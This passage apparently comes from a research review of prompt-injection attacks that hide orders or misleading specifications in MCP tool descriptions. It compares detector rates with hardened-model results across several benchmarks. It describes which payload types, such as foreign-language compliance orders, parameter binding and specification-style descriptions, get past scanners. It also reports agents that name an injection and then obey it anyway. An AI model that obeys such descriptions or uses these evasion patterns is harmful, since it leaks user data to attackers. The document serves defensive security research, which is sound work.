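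DataSentinel was useless for screening tools in both tests. In one, it flagged so much harmless documentation that an alert was very weak evidence of an attack, and in the other it missed every malicious tool.

### Descriptions with nothing obviously wrong

The malicious tools in that second test are the hardest to detect in any of these studies. They come from ContextLeak, an attack that gets an agent to choose a tool and pass it private information as an input. The information may be the user's request, the earlier conversation or the list of installed tools. A model trained for the purpose writes the tool's name and description, which present the information as something the tool needs to work properly. In the terms used here, this is a specification-style payload.

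Jia and colleagues ran four detectors on 200 of these tools and 200 benign ones. The ranges in the table cover the three kinds of information.

| Detector or scanner | Malicious tools caught | Benign tools flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 0–1% | 1–2% |
| DataSentinel | 0% | 0–1% |
| PromptArmor | 0–3% | 0% |
| MCPScan | 0% | 1% |

Prompt Guard flagged benign tools about as often as malicious ones, so its alerts did not help distinguish them. PromptArmor's failure is more surprising because it missed few injections in Shi and colleagues' tests with capable models. It seems to have succeeded there because those injections were orders inserted into unrelated text, whereas a ContextLeak description contains no separate order to pick out.

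MCPScan, from the Chinese company Ant Group, was built for MCP, so training on the wrong kind of text can't explain its result. Two of its three stages analyse a tool's source code, and in the third a language model labels the description as malicious, suspect or safe. Only the third stage applied here because the test tools had harmless code. A real attacker's tool would also need code to send the stolen information somewhere, which the other stages might find. But those stages couldn't analyse a server running on the attacker's own machine, because the scanner can't obtain its code.

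A deeper problem with the labels is that a legitimate tool and one built to steal data could have identical descriptions. A translation tool needs the user's text, for example, and a memory tool may need the whole conversation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate tools often need this kind of information and that strict filtering of inputs could disrupt them.

The benign half of the test consists of ordinary ToolBench tools. If few of them require the conversation history, a detector trained on these examples could score well by flagging every description that requires it, with few false positives. A harder test would pair each malicious description with a benign one that requires the same information for a legitimate purpose.

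### MindGuard and the agent's attention

MindGuard, a 2026 method from several of the researchers behind MCPTox, inspects the agent's own model as it decides what to do, rather than relying on the text alone. A language model computes each new token from the earlier ones, and its attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes. Large weights on a tool description can be evidence that it influenced a call, but they don't prove that it caused the decision.

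This should help most with shadowing, where the description of one tool changes how the agent uses another. If a user asks the agent to send an email and the description of a tool for adding numbers strongly influences the recipient's address, something is probably wrong, even if the description looks innocent. A false specification in the description of the tool the agent calls is likely to be harder to detect, because the agent is supposed to use that description when it fills in the inputs.

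Shaikh and Montaruli give MindGuard's precision as 94–99%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, so it doesn't measure how many attacks the method missed, and it falls when attacks are rarer than in the test. If half the test cases were poisoned but only one in a hundred is poisoned in use, precision would drop from 94% to about 14%, or from 99% to 50%.

Shaikh and Montaruli also point out that MindGuard needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell a model through an interface don't provide. Users of closed models therefore largely can't use MindGuard, just as they largely can't harden the model. MindGuard lacks the main practical advantage of a separate detector, that almost anyone can run one.

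### From a detection rate to harm prevented

A labelled test gives every attack the same weight, whether or not it would have worked. Suppose that a test contains *t<sub>i</sub>* attacks of type *i* and that a detector catches a share *d<sub>i</sub>* of them. Its overall detection rate is:

$$D = \frac{\sum_i t_i\, d_i}{\sum_i t_i}$$

The harm it prevents in use depends on other quantities. Let *n<sub>i</sub>* be the number of such attacks that reach users, *s<sub>i</sub>* the share of the caught ones that would have succeeded against the agent, and *h<sub>i</sub>* the average harm of a success. If the client blocks everything that the detector flags, the harm prevented is:

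$$\sum_i n_i\, d_i\, s_i\, h_i$$

A detector's detection rate can differ widely from the share of successful attacks it would stop, as two attack types from Shaikh and Montaruli show. Foreign-language instructions presented as compliance requirements succeeded in 66.0% of their runs, while the Unicode-encoding attacks never succeeded. On a test with equal numbers of both, a detector that catches only the foreign-language attacks and one that catches only the Unicode attacks would each have a detection rate of 50%. But against the agents in that study, only the detector that catches foreign-language attacks would stop any attacks that could work, and it would stop all of them. The rule-based scanner missed examples of both kinds, and each miss counts equally in its score of 20 out of 45.

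How much harm a missed attack does also depends on which agent the user runs. When Jia and colleagues tried 100 ContextLeak tools on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, it chose the malicious tool in 22 cases. A detector could have missed the other 78 without any harm to the user. With some of the other models they tested, agents chose the malicious tool more than 80% of the time, so the same misses would have done far more harm.

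Labelled tests are still worth running. They cost little, need no agent, and can show that a detector won't stop a particular attack, as a result like 0% on ContextLeak does. They also work well for measuring false alarms, because whether a detector flags a benign description doesn't depend on which agent would have used it. The main uncertainty in the false-alarm rate is whether the benign sample resembles the tools people install, and a company can reduce it by scanning the tools it already has.

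## Tests of agent models given poisoned descriptions

Researchers measure how often agents act on poisoned descriptions by giving an agent a poisoned tool list and an ordinary request, with no detector in place, and checking what the agent does. They mostly test models as the developers released them. Some of these models resist almost every attack. Their low attack success rates may be due to their training, but can also have other causes.

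### MCPTox in 2025

Wang and colleagues first released the MCPTox benchmark in August 2025. They report results for 20 agents but only 16 distinct models, because they tested four Qwen3 models with reasoning mode both on and off. In each test, they add a poisoned tool to a real server's tool list and give the agent a harmless request. They count the attack as successful if the agent calls one of the server's legitimate tools to do what the attacker wanted, whether or not the call causes any damage.

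They wrote the attacks from three templates:

| What the poisoned description orders | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Change an input to another tool, such as the recipient of an email | 46.7% |
| Do something else when the user asks for this tool's function | 36.7% |
| Do something extra before a common action, such as any file operation | 26.7% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that attacks that change a tool's input are the hardest to notice because the agent still calls the tool the user wanted. The average attack success rate across all 20 set-ups was 36.5%. Rates ranged from 5.1% for Qwen3-14B without reasoning to 72.8% for o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI.

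The model that explicitly refused most often, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the agent had usually carried on with the user's request. But in 18.9% of failures, it called the poisoned tool itself. MCPTox doesn't count these calls as successful attacks because the attack was meant to work through a legitimate tool, but a user would probably not consider them safe.

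The researchers conclude that more capable models are often more susceptible. Their evidence on reasoning is strong, since switching it on raised the attack success rate against each Qwen3 model by between 22 and 35 percentage points. Their evidence on size is weaker, because with reasoning on or off, the 14-billion-parameter model had the lowest rate and the 32-billion-parameter model the highest, with the smallest and largest models in between.

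Small changes in wording greatly affected the attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Putting the order inside emphasis tags raised the average success rate by 2.0 points, but for Claude 3.7 Sonnet it cut the success of the input-changing attacks from 47.7% in plain text to 6.4%. Telling the model to ignore its previous instructions instead raised the rate to 53.7%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had apparently learned to resist orders in one conspicuous format.

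Wang and colleagues also copied InjecAgent's injections, which were written for tool results, into tool descriptions. On Qwen3-8B with reasoning, these succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for MCPTox's own attacks. The InjecAgent injections probably fail because they include no condition for when to act and no justification for acting, so the model treats them as one more entry in a long tool list. Reusing an older injection test in this way would wrongly suggest that Qwen3-8B was almost perfectly hardened.

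### MCP Security Bench and the extra parameter

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 65 user tasks, 304 benign tools and 405 malicious variants, in which the tools actually run. For most attacks, success is judged by the state of the agent's workspace afterwards, for example whether a file has changed. The average success rate across ten models and 12 types of attack was 40.35%.

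That average is a poor measure of tool poisoning, because many of the attacks arrive in a tool's result. Two of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested individually rely only on metadata. One appends an order to the description, written as a message from the user. The other adds an unnecessary parameter for the name of the agent's language model. The last column of the table covers all 12 types of attack.

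| Model | Order in the description | Extra parameter | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 66.9% | 93.8% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.5% | 36.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5 | 48.9% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 92.5% | 86.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 95.0% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 98.8% | 61.0% |
| Average of all ten models | 20.2% | 76.5% | 56.5% |

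Llama 3.3 never obeyed the order but almost always filled in the extra parameter. The parameter is the closest either benchmark comes to a specification-style payload, since it looks like part of the tool's normal interface and contains no order to refuse. But the test favours the attacker, because the information is nearly worthless and the agent had no unpoisoned version of the tool to choose instead. The model might well refuse more often if the parameter required a private document.

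Zhang and colleagues also report that stronger models are more vulnerable. Calculated from their figures, the correlation between user tasks completed and average attack success is 0.81. But for attacks that put commands in tool descriptions, it is 0.31, which is too weak to distinguish from no relationship with only ten models. So the pattern comes largely from the other attacks and gives little reason to expect a better model to be worse at resisting commands in tool descriptions.

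### Shaikh and Montaruli's matrix

Shaikh and Montaruli ran the most detailed test, on 22–24 July 2026, for a workshop in November. They tested every combination of 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 ways of running an agent (eleven frameworks and direct use of the model's API). In each of the 9,720 combinations, the agent connected to a legitimate server with five working tools for files and web requests, and to a malicious server. The workspace contained a planted secret, and a monitoring server at the attacker's address logged every request it received.

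The team skipped 268 combinations, mostly because some frameworks couldn't run GPT-5.5, and 237 others ended in errors. Of the remaining 9,215 runs, 2,113 were successful attacks, a rate of 22.9%. Shaikh and Montaruli sort these by the strength of the evidence:

| Strongest evidence of success | Runs | Share of successes | Share of all scored runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sent the attacker's tool call | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |
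| The monitoring server also received a request, but without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The monitoring server received the secret | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |

The top row mixes harmless calls with potential leaks that the set-up could not confirm, so the 2.8% is not an estimate of how often real data would leak. In 1,067 of the row's 1,371 runs, the agent called a tool on the malicious server, which logged the call and returned a dummy answer without contacting the monitoring server. A real attacker would already have received whatever the agent put in that call. Another 290 runs involved reading a planted file, which needs no network.

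Shaikh and Montaruli reviewed 1,259 transcripts by hand. The measurements were fairly stable. A second full run changed the overall rate by 0.1 percentage points, but it also changed 6.5% of the individual verdicts, which matters for models with few successful attacks.

#### Differences between frameworks

Nine of the 12 set-ups, including the direct API, had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. The three exceptions have mechanical explanations:

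- AG2, at 4.6%, rarely completed the outgoing call that the attack needed, even when the model had asked for it.
- Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, refuses to register two tools with the same name. This stopped 14 scenarios before the model received anything, and the study counted those 250 runs as resistance. Without them the rate is 25.0%, in line with the nine.
- smolagents, at 34.4%, presents tools as Python objects and has the model write code to call them. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that this bypasses safety training based on structured tool definitions.

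Rates for individual models differed more across the nine similar set-ups than the averages did. The rate for Llama 4 Maverick varied by 36.5 points, and the median variation for a model was 10.2 points. This gives some support to Huang and colleagues' view that the choice of client matters.

The most successful type of attack was parameter binding, which targets the values that an agent passes to a tool and worked in 51.9% of runs. That figure apparently comes from a single scenario, which also got past the study's own rule-based scanner.

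#### Differences between models

The choice of model made far more difference than the choice of framework.

| Developer | Attack success rate by model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 0.4%, Opus 4.8 1.5%, Sonnet 5 1.9%, Haiku 4.5 12.5%, Sonnet 4.5 14.5% |
| DeepSeek | R1 3.6%, V3.2 44.0% |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B 4.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 12.4%, GPT-OSS-120B 38.1% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 21.6%, Ministral 3 14B 34.3%, Mistral Large 3 43.7% |
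| Zhipu | GLM-5 24.3% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout 28.1%, Llama 4 Maverick 44.1% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Next-80B 29.8% |
| Amazon | Nova Pro 49.7% |

Attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time against Anthropic's three newer models and more than 12% of the time against its two older ones. The order of the top three means little, since attacks succeeded in only two, eight and ten runs. Mistral's newer model, Large 3, was about twice as susceptible as Large 2. Neither age nor size predicts a model's resistance across developers, and the 2025 warning that capable models are the most exposed no longer holds for the models at the top of the table.

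### Naming the attack and then complying

In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the tool call the attacker wanted anyway. Shaikh and Montaruli call this "narrate-then-comply". A model's commentary and its tool call are separate parts of its output, so training could in principle make the warning more likely without making the call less likely.

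In only four of the 527 runs, the agent gave a warning but still made the call. A test that searched the transcripts for warnings would have counted these four as successful defences, so a study must score the calls and not the accompanying text. The warning doesn't help the user unless the client stops the agent before the call goes out.

Explicit refusal and actual resistance also differed in the other models. Claude Opus 4.8 resisted the attack in 522 runs. It cited the poisoned description when refusing in 223 of them, and in the other 299 it didn't comply but gave no explicit refusal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused explicitly in 17 runs, and attacks succeeded in 77. The most susceptible models, such as Nova Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, complied with no sign of recognising the attack.

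### Whether training explains the low rates

Shaikh and Montaruli think the best predictor of resistance is how much each developer invests in alignment, the training meant to make a model behave as intended. They acknowledge that differences in tokenisation and context handling may contribute. But they compared finished products and had no data on how the nine developers trained them. OpenAI has described its training against generated attacks in connection with GPT-5.6, whereas the matrix covers GPT-5.5. Isolating the effect of training requires comparing the same model before and after that training, as in the experiments on Meta-SecAlign and RAISED.

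The refusals are the best evidence in the matrix that some of the resistance is in the model itself. In MCPTox, every model refused in less than 3% of cases. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 42% of its scored runs and gave the poisoned description as the reason. The two tests use different attacks, but the gap is too large to be due to that alone, and training on injections is the most natural explanation.

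#### Models that may not have called tools

DeepSeek-R1's rate of 3.6% is one of the lowest in the matrix, but its rate in MCPTox was 70.9%. Neither team explains the difference. One clue is that R1's rate was identical in all nine similar set-ups. The simplest explanation is that the rate was zero in each, which would put all 19 successful attacks on R1 in the other three frameworks. One of those is smolagents, where the model writes code instead of a structured tool call.

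R1 may therefore have been unable to produce usable tool calls in most of the frameworks, in which case neither attacks nor honest requests could have worked. The same may be true of Gemma 3, whose rate also didn't vary across the nine frameworks. Shaikh and Montaruli can't rule this out, because they didn't measure how often the agents completed their tasks when nothing was poisoned.

#### A filter in front of Claude Fable 5

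Claude Fable 5 has the lowest attack success rate, 0.4%, but a separate filter may account for part of this result. The provider's content filter ended 43 of the model's 45 runs under CrewAI and 25 of its 45 under Pydantic AI before the model produced any output. The study counted these runs as errors and excluded them from the rate. If every error had been a successful attack, the rate would have been 13.5%, or about 72 successes in 535 runs.

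Shaikh and Montaruli give an upper limit of 13.5%, which is very cautious in its treatment of the excluded runs. It assumes that Fable 5 would have complied every time the filter was triggered, although attacks almost never succeeded in the runs that the study scored.

But the 0.4% might have been higher without the filter. All the models ran through the same cloud service, so the filter was presumably active in the other ten set-ups too. A blocked reply there might have looked like an agent that made no tool call, which the study would have scored as resistance. Errors reported under two frameworks suggest that the filter intervened often. Under Pydantic AI, for example, the rule against duplicate names stopped 14 of the 45 scenarios, and the cloud service rejected another because its tool name was invalid. That left at most 30 that could reach the model, and 25 ended in an error. If the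 filter blocked a similar share elsewhere, the 0.4% mostly reflects the provider's detector, and there is very little evidence about Fable 5's own resistance.

This is an inference, and checking it would require the raw replies from every framework. It is also unclear whether the filter reacted to the poisoned description or to something in the test environment that would have caused the same refusal with an unpoisoned tool list. A deployer who uses the same service gets the protection either way, but in the second case ordinary work would also fail.

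#### Familiar scenarios and newer models

Every model faced the same 45 scenarios, all of which implement or extend published techniques. Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that a model may score well because its training data included similar attacks. Such learning is useful, but the score would overestimate the model's resistance to new wording. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reaction to emphasis tags in MCPTox is a small example of how narrow such learning can be.

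*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that get their tools from web pages. In the attack, a third-party script on the page adds an unnecessary tool whose description contains an instruction to call it before a legitimate step. The attack counts as successful if the agent calls the tool and sends it data from the task.

| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
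|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o 72% | GPT-5.4 78% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 75% | Claude Opus 4.6 38% |
| Google | not tested | Gemini 2.5 Flash 62% |

The samples seem to be about 40 runs per model, so the small rise for OpenAI's models could be chance, but the fall for Anthropic's probably isn't. That fall matches the matrix, where Anthropic's newer models did better than its older ones. Yet 38% is far above the 1.5% for the later Opus 4.8, and without a common test we can't tell how much of that gap comes from the model and how much from the attack.

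Opus 4.6's results varied just as widely. It never called the malicious tool when Lee and colleagues buried the order in a 1,203-word description, but neither did Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so newer training can't explain this. In a smaller follow-up with one task and a tool named as an audit log, Opus 4.6 obeyed a short order every time, but it never did when the researchers also added parameter documentation that encouraged the agent to include sensitive data.

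Without the order, that parameter documentation never worked on Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 but always worked on Gemini. This seems to conflict with the MSB results, in which GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet nearly always filled in the extra parameter. The results may differ because the agents in MSB needed the tool for their task, while the audit log was unnecessary. Misleading parameter documentation may do little to make an agent call a tool but still control what the agent sends once it has a reason to call it.

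None of these studies includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.1, which all came out after the July runs. Results for a single model vary so much with the wording of the attack that the figures for their predecessors are a poor basis for predicting how these three handle poisoned descriptions.

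## Experiments that put the same attacks to both defences

Most studies test detectors and agents on different attacks, but Dai and colleagues ran the same ten attack methods against five detectors and scanners, the two Meta-SecAlign models, and a model of their own, hardened on poisoned tool descriptions. Their model resisted most of the subtler attacks better than the detectors did. But crude attacks that the detectors always caught still worked on it, and it became noticeably worse at choosing tools.

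### Ten attack methods on three benchmarks

The tasks come from MCPTox (75 tasks), MSB (16) and MCP-SafetyBench (18), another 2026 benchmark of poisoned tools. For each task, the team wrote three test requests and did not use them to produce the poisoned descriptions, so no attack could be fitted to their exact wording.

Three of the attack methods are fixed templates that add an overt instruction to the tool description: Combined, the similar Enhanced-2, and Enhanced-1, which uses emphasis tags. MCP-ITP and AttackMove refine an added instruction through repeated trials. PISmith and CTH are models trained by reinforcement learning to write injections, and the team used two versions of each. The tenth method is GRAFT, the team's own specification-style attack.

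The table gives the success rates of stealthy attacks, averaged over six models that neither the team nor Meta had given added training against injection. All five detectors and scanners screened the tool descriptions.

| Attack methods | MSB | MCP-SafetyBench | MCPTox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fixed templates | 0.0% | 0.0–7.4% | 0.0% |
| AttackMove and MCP-ITP | 60.4–70.9% | 37.0–55.5% | 18.8–38.0% |
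| Both CTH models and PISmith-Nano | 52.1–71.9% | 49.1–63.9% | 27.2–35.7% |
| PISmith-4o | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GRAFT | 93.8% | 81.5% | 63.8% |

The templates fail here because the detectors catch them. With no defence, the templates succeeded on Qwen3.8-27B in 73% to 77% of MCPTox cases. The 7.4% comes from a single result, in which Combined supposedly got past the detectors and succeeded on Llama-3.3-70B in 44.4% of cases. That result is probably an error, since the detectors flagged every Combined description on the same benchmark.

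MCPTox is the hardest of the three sets for an attacker because its requests specify the value the user wants. If the user asks for a particular report, the poisoned description has to make the agent open a different file. Requests in the two smaller sets don't specify a value, so the description only has to supply one. MCPTox is also by far the largest set, which makes its results the most useful.

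Percentages from such small test sets look more precise than they are. Dai and colleagues give GRAFT's average on MSB as 95.32% in one place and 93.8% in another. The lower figure covers the six models in the table, and the higher one adds the two Meta-SecAlign models, on which GRAFT succeeded every time. With 16 tasks, each task is worth 6.25 percentage points, so the gap between the averages means nothing. In the MCPTox figures, the undefended results for the templates fit 84 cases instead of 75, presumably because the team ran them on the full set before removing nine ambiguous items.

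### Meta-SecAlign and the models it came from

Meta made the two Meta-SecAlign models by training Llama models that Dai and colleagues also tested, so the effect of that training can be read off directly. These are the stealthy rates on MCPTox:

| Attack | Llama 8B | Meta-SecAlign 8B | Llama 70B | Meta-SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAFT | 62.7% | 59.5% | 62.2% | 56.0% |
| CTH-Luna | 40.7% | 35.1% | 39.5% | 35.0% |
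| PISmith-Nano | 32.0% | 22.7% | 32.0% | 30.7% |
| CTH-Terra | 24.0% | 14.7% | 30.7% | 24.0% |
| AttackMove | 18.7% | 9.3% | 34.7% | 16.0% |
| MCP-ITP | 2.7% | 0.0% | 6.7% | 4.0% |

Every rate fell, but GRAFT's fell by only three or four tasks, which could easily be chance. AttackMove's rate roughly halved on both models.

These figures are for Meta-SecAlign with the detectors in front of it. An attack that gets past both the detectors and the model would also succeed against the model alone, so GRAFT would have succeeded against the 70-billion-parameter version alone in at least 56% of tasks.

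Meta-SecAlign's training treats tool descriptions as trusted text, which suggested that it would not help against tool poisoning. The AttackMove results indicate that some of the learned resistance carries over anyway, at least to short orders. Further evidence comes from a test in which Dai and colleagues limited the trained writers to about the length of GRAFT's descriptions. CTH-Luna's stealthy rate on MCPTox was then 17% on Llama 70B and 1% on Meta-SecAlign 70B. Without the limit, CTH-Luna's descriptions averaged 805 tokens, against 70 for GRAFT, and Meta-SecAlign's training made little difference.

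A cap on description length would therefore help a hardened model against this kind of attack. According to Dai and colleagues, OpenAI already rejects descriptions of more than 1,024 characters, or roughly 250 tokens. GRAFT's descriptions are short enough to fit within that limit several times over.

On MCP-SafetyBench, some attacks did better against the hardened 70B model than against ordinary Llama 70B. AttackMove's stealthy rate rose from 22.2% to 55.6%, MCP-ITP's from 11.1% to 44.4% and CTH-Luna's from 61.1% to 88.9%. Each increase amounts to five or six of the 18 tasks. One possible reason is that ordinary Llama 70B often fails to produce a working tool call, which would also stop it from completing the attacker's call. Chen and colleagues found this fault when they built Meta-SecAlign, whose training largely fixed it.

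#### A commercial model with injection training

One of the six models in the averages, GPT-5.6-Luna, has probably been hardened. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, an injection-writing model similar to PISmith and CTH, and Luna presumably shares that training. On MCPTox, the stealthy rates of the two CTH models and PISmith-Nano were between 4.4% and 8.8% on Luna, compared with 28.0% to 49.3% on Qwen3.8-27B.

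But AttackMove reached 56.0% on Luna, its highest rate on any of the six models, and GRAFT reached 62.7%. The team tuned AttackMove separately to each model, which may be why it found a weakness that the ready-made injection writers did not. Luna was also much less resistant on MSB, where the same three attacks succeeded undetected in 69% to 75% of tasks. The difference between the benchmarks suggests that Luna is good at keeping to a value the user has stated but much worse at doubting a value that a description supplies.

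### A model trained on poisoned descriptions

Dai and colleagues built their own hardened model by training Qwen3.8-27B with DPO, the preference method behind Meta-SecAlign, but they placed the attacks in tool descriptions. Each training example combined an ordinary user request with a description that GRAFT had poisoned. The preferred response was the call the user wanted, and the rejected one was the call with the attacker's value. A further stage used unpoisoned descriptions, with the correct call preferred over an invalid or empty one, so that the model would not learn to avoid tools.

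The training cut GRAFT's attack success rate from 84.4% to 37.8% on requests kept out of training. It also cut the rates of all nine methods that it had not covered. The table sets these results beside those of the detectors, with the same model and the same attacks:

| Attack | Success before and after adding five detectors | Success before and after DPO training |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced-1 | 77.4% → 0.0% | 75.6% → 33.3% |
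| Enhanced-2 | 75.0% → 0.0% | 73.3% → 13.3% |
| Combined | 72.6% → 0.0% | 82.1% → 6.7% |
| PISmith-4o | 52.0% → 1.3% | 44.4% → 0.0% |
| PISmith-Nano | 60.0% → 28.0% | 55.6% → 0.0% |
| MCP-ITP | 85.3% → 33.0% | 66.7% → 26.7% |
| AttackMove | 81.3% → 36.0% | 68.9% → 28.9% |
| CTH-Luna | 86.7% → 43.7% | 85.0% → 22.2% |
| CTH-Terra | 77.3% → 49.3% | 71.1% → 17.8% |
| GRAFT | 88.0% → 72.0% | 84.4% → 37.8% |

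The detector results are for MCPTox and the DPO results are for a smaller held-out set, so the starting success rates differ. A fairer comparison is the share of successful attacks that still succeed under each defence. For GRAFT, about 82% still succeed against the detectors and 45% after the training. For CTH-Terra, the shares are 64% and 25%. For AttackMove and MCP-ITP, the shares are nearly the same under both defences, at around 40%.

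The detectors stop every template attack, but the trained model still follows a third of the orders in emphasis tags. It was trained on GRAFT's documentation, which contains no such tags and hardly any orders. The free scanner MCP-Shield would close that gap, because it flags every description that contains orders in these tags.

This comparison favours the hardened model, which was trained on attacks the team had generated for the purpose. The detectors were used off the shelf and had presumably never been trained on anything like GRAFT. Dai and colleagues did not train a detector on GRAFT's descriptions. Mattsson and colleagues' classifiers caught every MCPTox attack in their test after training on others from the same source, so a detector with similar preparation might catch far more than 18.7% of GRAFT. It is unclear whether it could do so without also flagging honest documentation,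 which GRAFT's text is meant to resemble.

#### What the training cost

The DPO model chose the right tool in 78.0% of cases when no tool descriptions were poisoned, down from 93.3%. If the errors are independent, a task that needs five correct choices in a row would succeed about 29% of the time instead of 71%.

By comparison, at most 5.2% of the benign MCPTox descriptions triggered any of the five detectors. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but on these figures the hardened model would interfere with users' ordinary work much more than the detectors would.

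Dai and colleagues also tested the model on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, and its score barely changed (85.26% before training and 85.31% after). A developer who checked only general ability would have missed the damage. The team's method of preserving tool use may have contributed to that damage. In the stage with honest descriptions, the rejected response was an invalid or empty call, so the model was trained to make a valid call but not to choose between two plausible tools.

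Lower competence also reduces attack success, since an agent that picks the wrong tool may fail to carry out the attack. That can explain only a small part of the improvement. If the training had merely made GRAFT's successes fail as often as it made correct choices fail, the attack success rate would have fallen to:

$$84.4\% \times \frac{78.0}{93.3} \approx 70.6\%$$

The measured rate was 37.8%, so the model did learn some genuine resistance.

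The direction of the main result seems reliable, because all ten attacks became less successful, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Most of the published rates are consistent with a test of 45 requests, which at three requests per task would be only 15 tasks. For 17 successes in 45 attempts, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 25% to 52%. The interval for the lost utility is similarly wide. Requests that share a tool are also not independent, so the real uncertainty is greater than these intervals indicate.

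Dai and colleagues call this defence adaptive because they built it with knowledge of the attack. The attack was not adapted to the defence, since GRAFT still used the frozen original model as its optimiser rather than the DPO-trained model. An attacker who tuned descriptions to the DPO-trained model might recover some of the lost success.

### Descriptions tuned to one detector

Descriptions that evade one detector often fail to evade another. AttackMove used Prompt Guard's verdicts to tune its descriptions on MCPTox, and almost all of them got past Prompt Guard, but Snyk's scanner flagged 42.7% of them. MCP-ITP uses a language model as its built-in detector, yet Prompt Guard flagged 52.0% of its descriptions on MCPTox and 44.4% on MCP-SafetyBench.

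Dai and colleagues conclude that evading one detector does not generalise to others. The Prompt Guard result for MCP-ITP supports this well. The Snyk result is harder to interpret because Snyk flagged almost the same number of MCPTox descriptions for Combined, Enhanced-1 and AttackMove (32, 33 and 32 out of 75). As with Cisco's similar counts, the scanner may have reacted partly to the value that all three attacks insert. If so, AttackMove failed against Snyk because it did not change the part that the scanner recognises.

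Snyk also lost its advantage on the two smaller benchmarks, where it flagged nothing, not even the templates with orders to ignore earlier instructions. None of the five detectors flagged any AttackMove description on MSB, and together they flagged one in 18 on MCP-SafetyBench. Someone who ran only those tests would have concluded that evading Prompt Guard was enough to evade every detector.

GRAFT got past all the detectors more often than the methods that received detector feedback, although it received none itself. Adding more detectors of the same type does little against such an attack. On MCPTox, all five detectors together flagged 18.7% of GRAFT's descriptions, while the best single detector flagged 13.3%.

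### Whether detectors and agents fail on the same descriptions

The results from Dai and colleagues also make it possible to check whether detectors and agents fail independently. If they do, GRAFT's stealthy rate on MCPTox with Qwen3.8-27B should be its attack success rate multiplied by the share of its descriptions that the detectors miss:

$$88.0\% \times 81.3\% = 71.5\%$$

The measured stealthy rate was 72.0%, or 54 of 75 tasks, which is the closest whole number of tasks to the prediction. The detectors flagged 14 of GRAFT's descriptions, and 12 of those would have worked. So the detectors were no better at catching its effective descriptions than its ineffective ones.

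The same calculation came within 2.5 points of the result for the two CTH models, MCP-ITP and PISmith-4o. The largest gaps were about five points, with AttackMove's result below the prediction and PISmith-Nano's above it. With 75 tasks, neither gap is large enough to support a strong conclusion.

This near-independence applies within each attack method, and to a model that the team had not hardened. Both defences can still be weak against the same method. GRAFT has the lowest detection rate of the ten attacks and is also the one on which the DPO model fails most often.

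Nobody tested the detectors in front of the DPO model, which is the combination a cautious developer would want to know about. A rough estimate is possible if the MCPTox detection rates apply to the held-out tasks and if failures are independent within each method:

| Attacker's choice | Detectors miss | DPO model succumbs | Both fail, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten methods equally often | 32.3% | 18.7% | 7.7% |
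| GRAFT only | 81.3% | 37.8% | 30.7% |

Multiplying the overall averages in the top row would give 6.0%. The estimate is higher because the same methods tend to succeed more often against both defences. The overlap is only moderate, though, because the detectors catch every order in emphasis tags, which are the DPO model's other main weakness.

For GRAFT alone, the true figure could lie between 19.1% and 37.8% even if both component rates are exact. It would be near the top of that range if the held-out tasks come mostly from the two smaller benchmarks, where the detectors flagged no GRAFT descriptions.

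#### Scanner misses and agent failures by type of payload

Shaikh and Montaruli tested only a simple scanner with fixed checks, but they applied it to the same 45 scenarios that they ran on 18 agent models. This makes it possible to ask how often the payloads it missed would have worked. For four types they give a separate attack success rate:

| Payload that the scanner missed | Attack success rate on agents |
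|---|---|
| Compliance requirement in Chinese or German | 66.0% |
| Attacker's value for a tool's input (parameter binding) | 51.9% |
| Claim that the tool was registered during the session | 3.8% |
| Text in invisible characters | 0.0% |

The average over all scenarios was 22.9%. The two highest rates that Shaikh and Montaruli report for any kind of payload are both in this table, so the scanner missed the kinds of payload that agents acted on most often. The two defences don't always fail together, because the scanner also missed invisible text that no agent acted on.

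The scanner's misses include none of the eight other attack types, so it apparently rejected everything in them. Agents fell for those types between 3.3% and 24.3% of the time, averaging about 16%, compared with about 30% for the four types in the table. Because there are so few types in each group and the rates for the four vary so much, this only weakly suggests that the attacks a scanner misses are more dangerous than those it catches.

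The foreign-language payload gets past both defences with a plain order, so not all shared weaknesses are specification-style. The scanner misses it because its patterns are in English, and Shaikh and Montaruli think the agents obey it because their safety training is weaker in other languages. A detector trained on several languages might remove this shared weakness without any progress on false documentation.

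These success rates also pool all 18 models, most of which are far more susceptible than the newest ones. They don't show which payloads were used in the few successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Sonnet 5.

### Giving a filter the user's request

Dai and colleagues also tested Firewall, which, unlike most detectors, uses the user's request. It has two language models. One receives the user's task, the tool description and the agent's proposed call, and removes inputs that the task does not seem to need. The other cleans the results that tools return.

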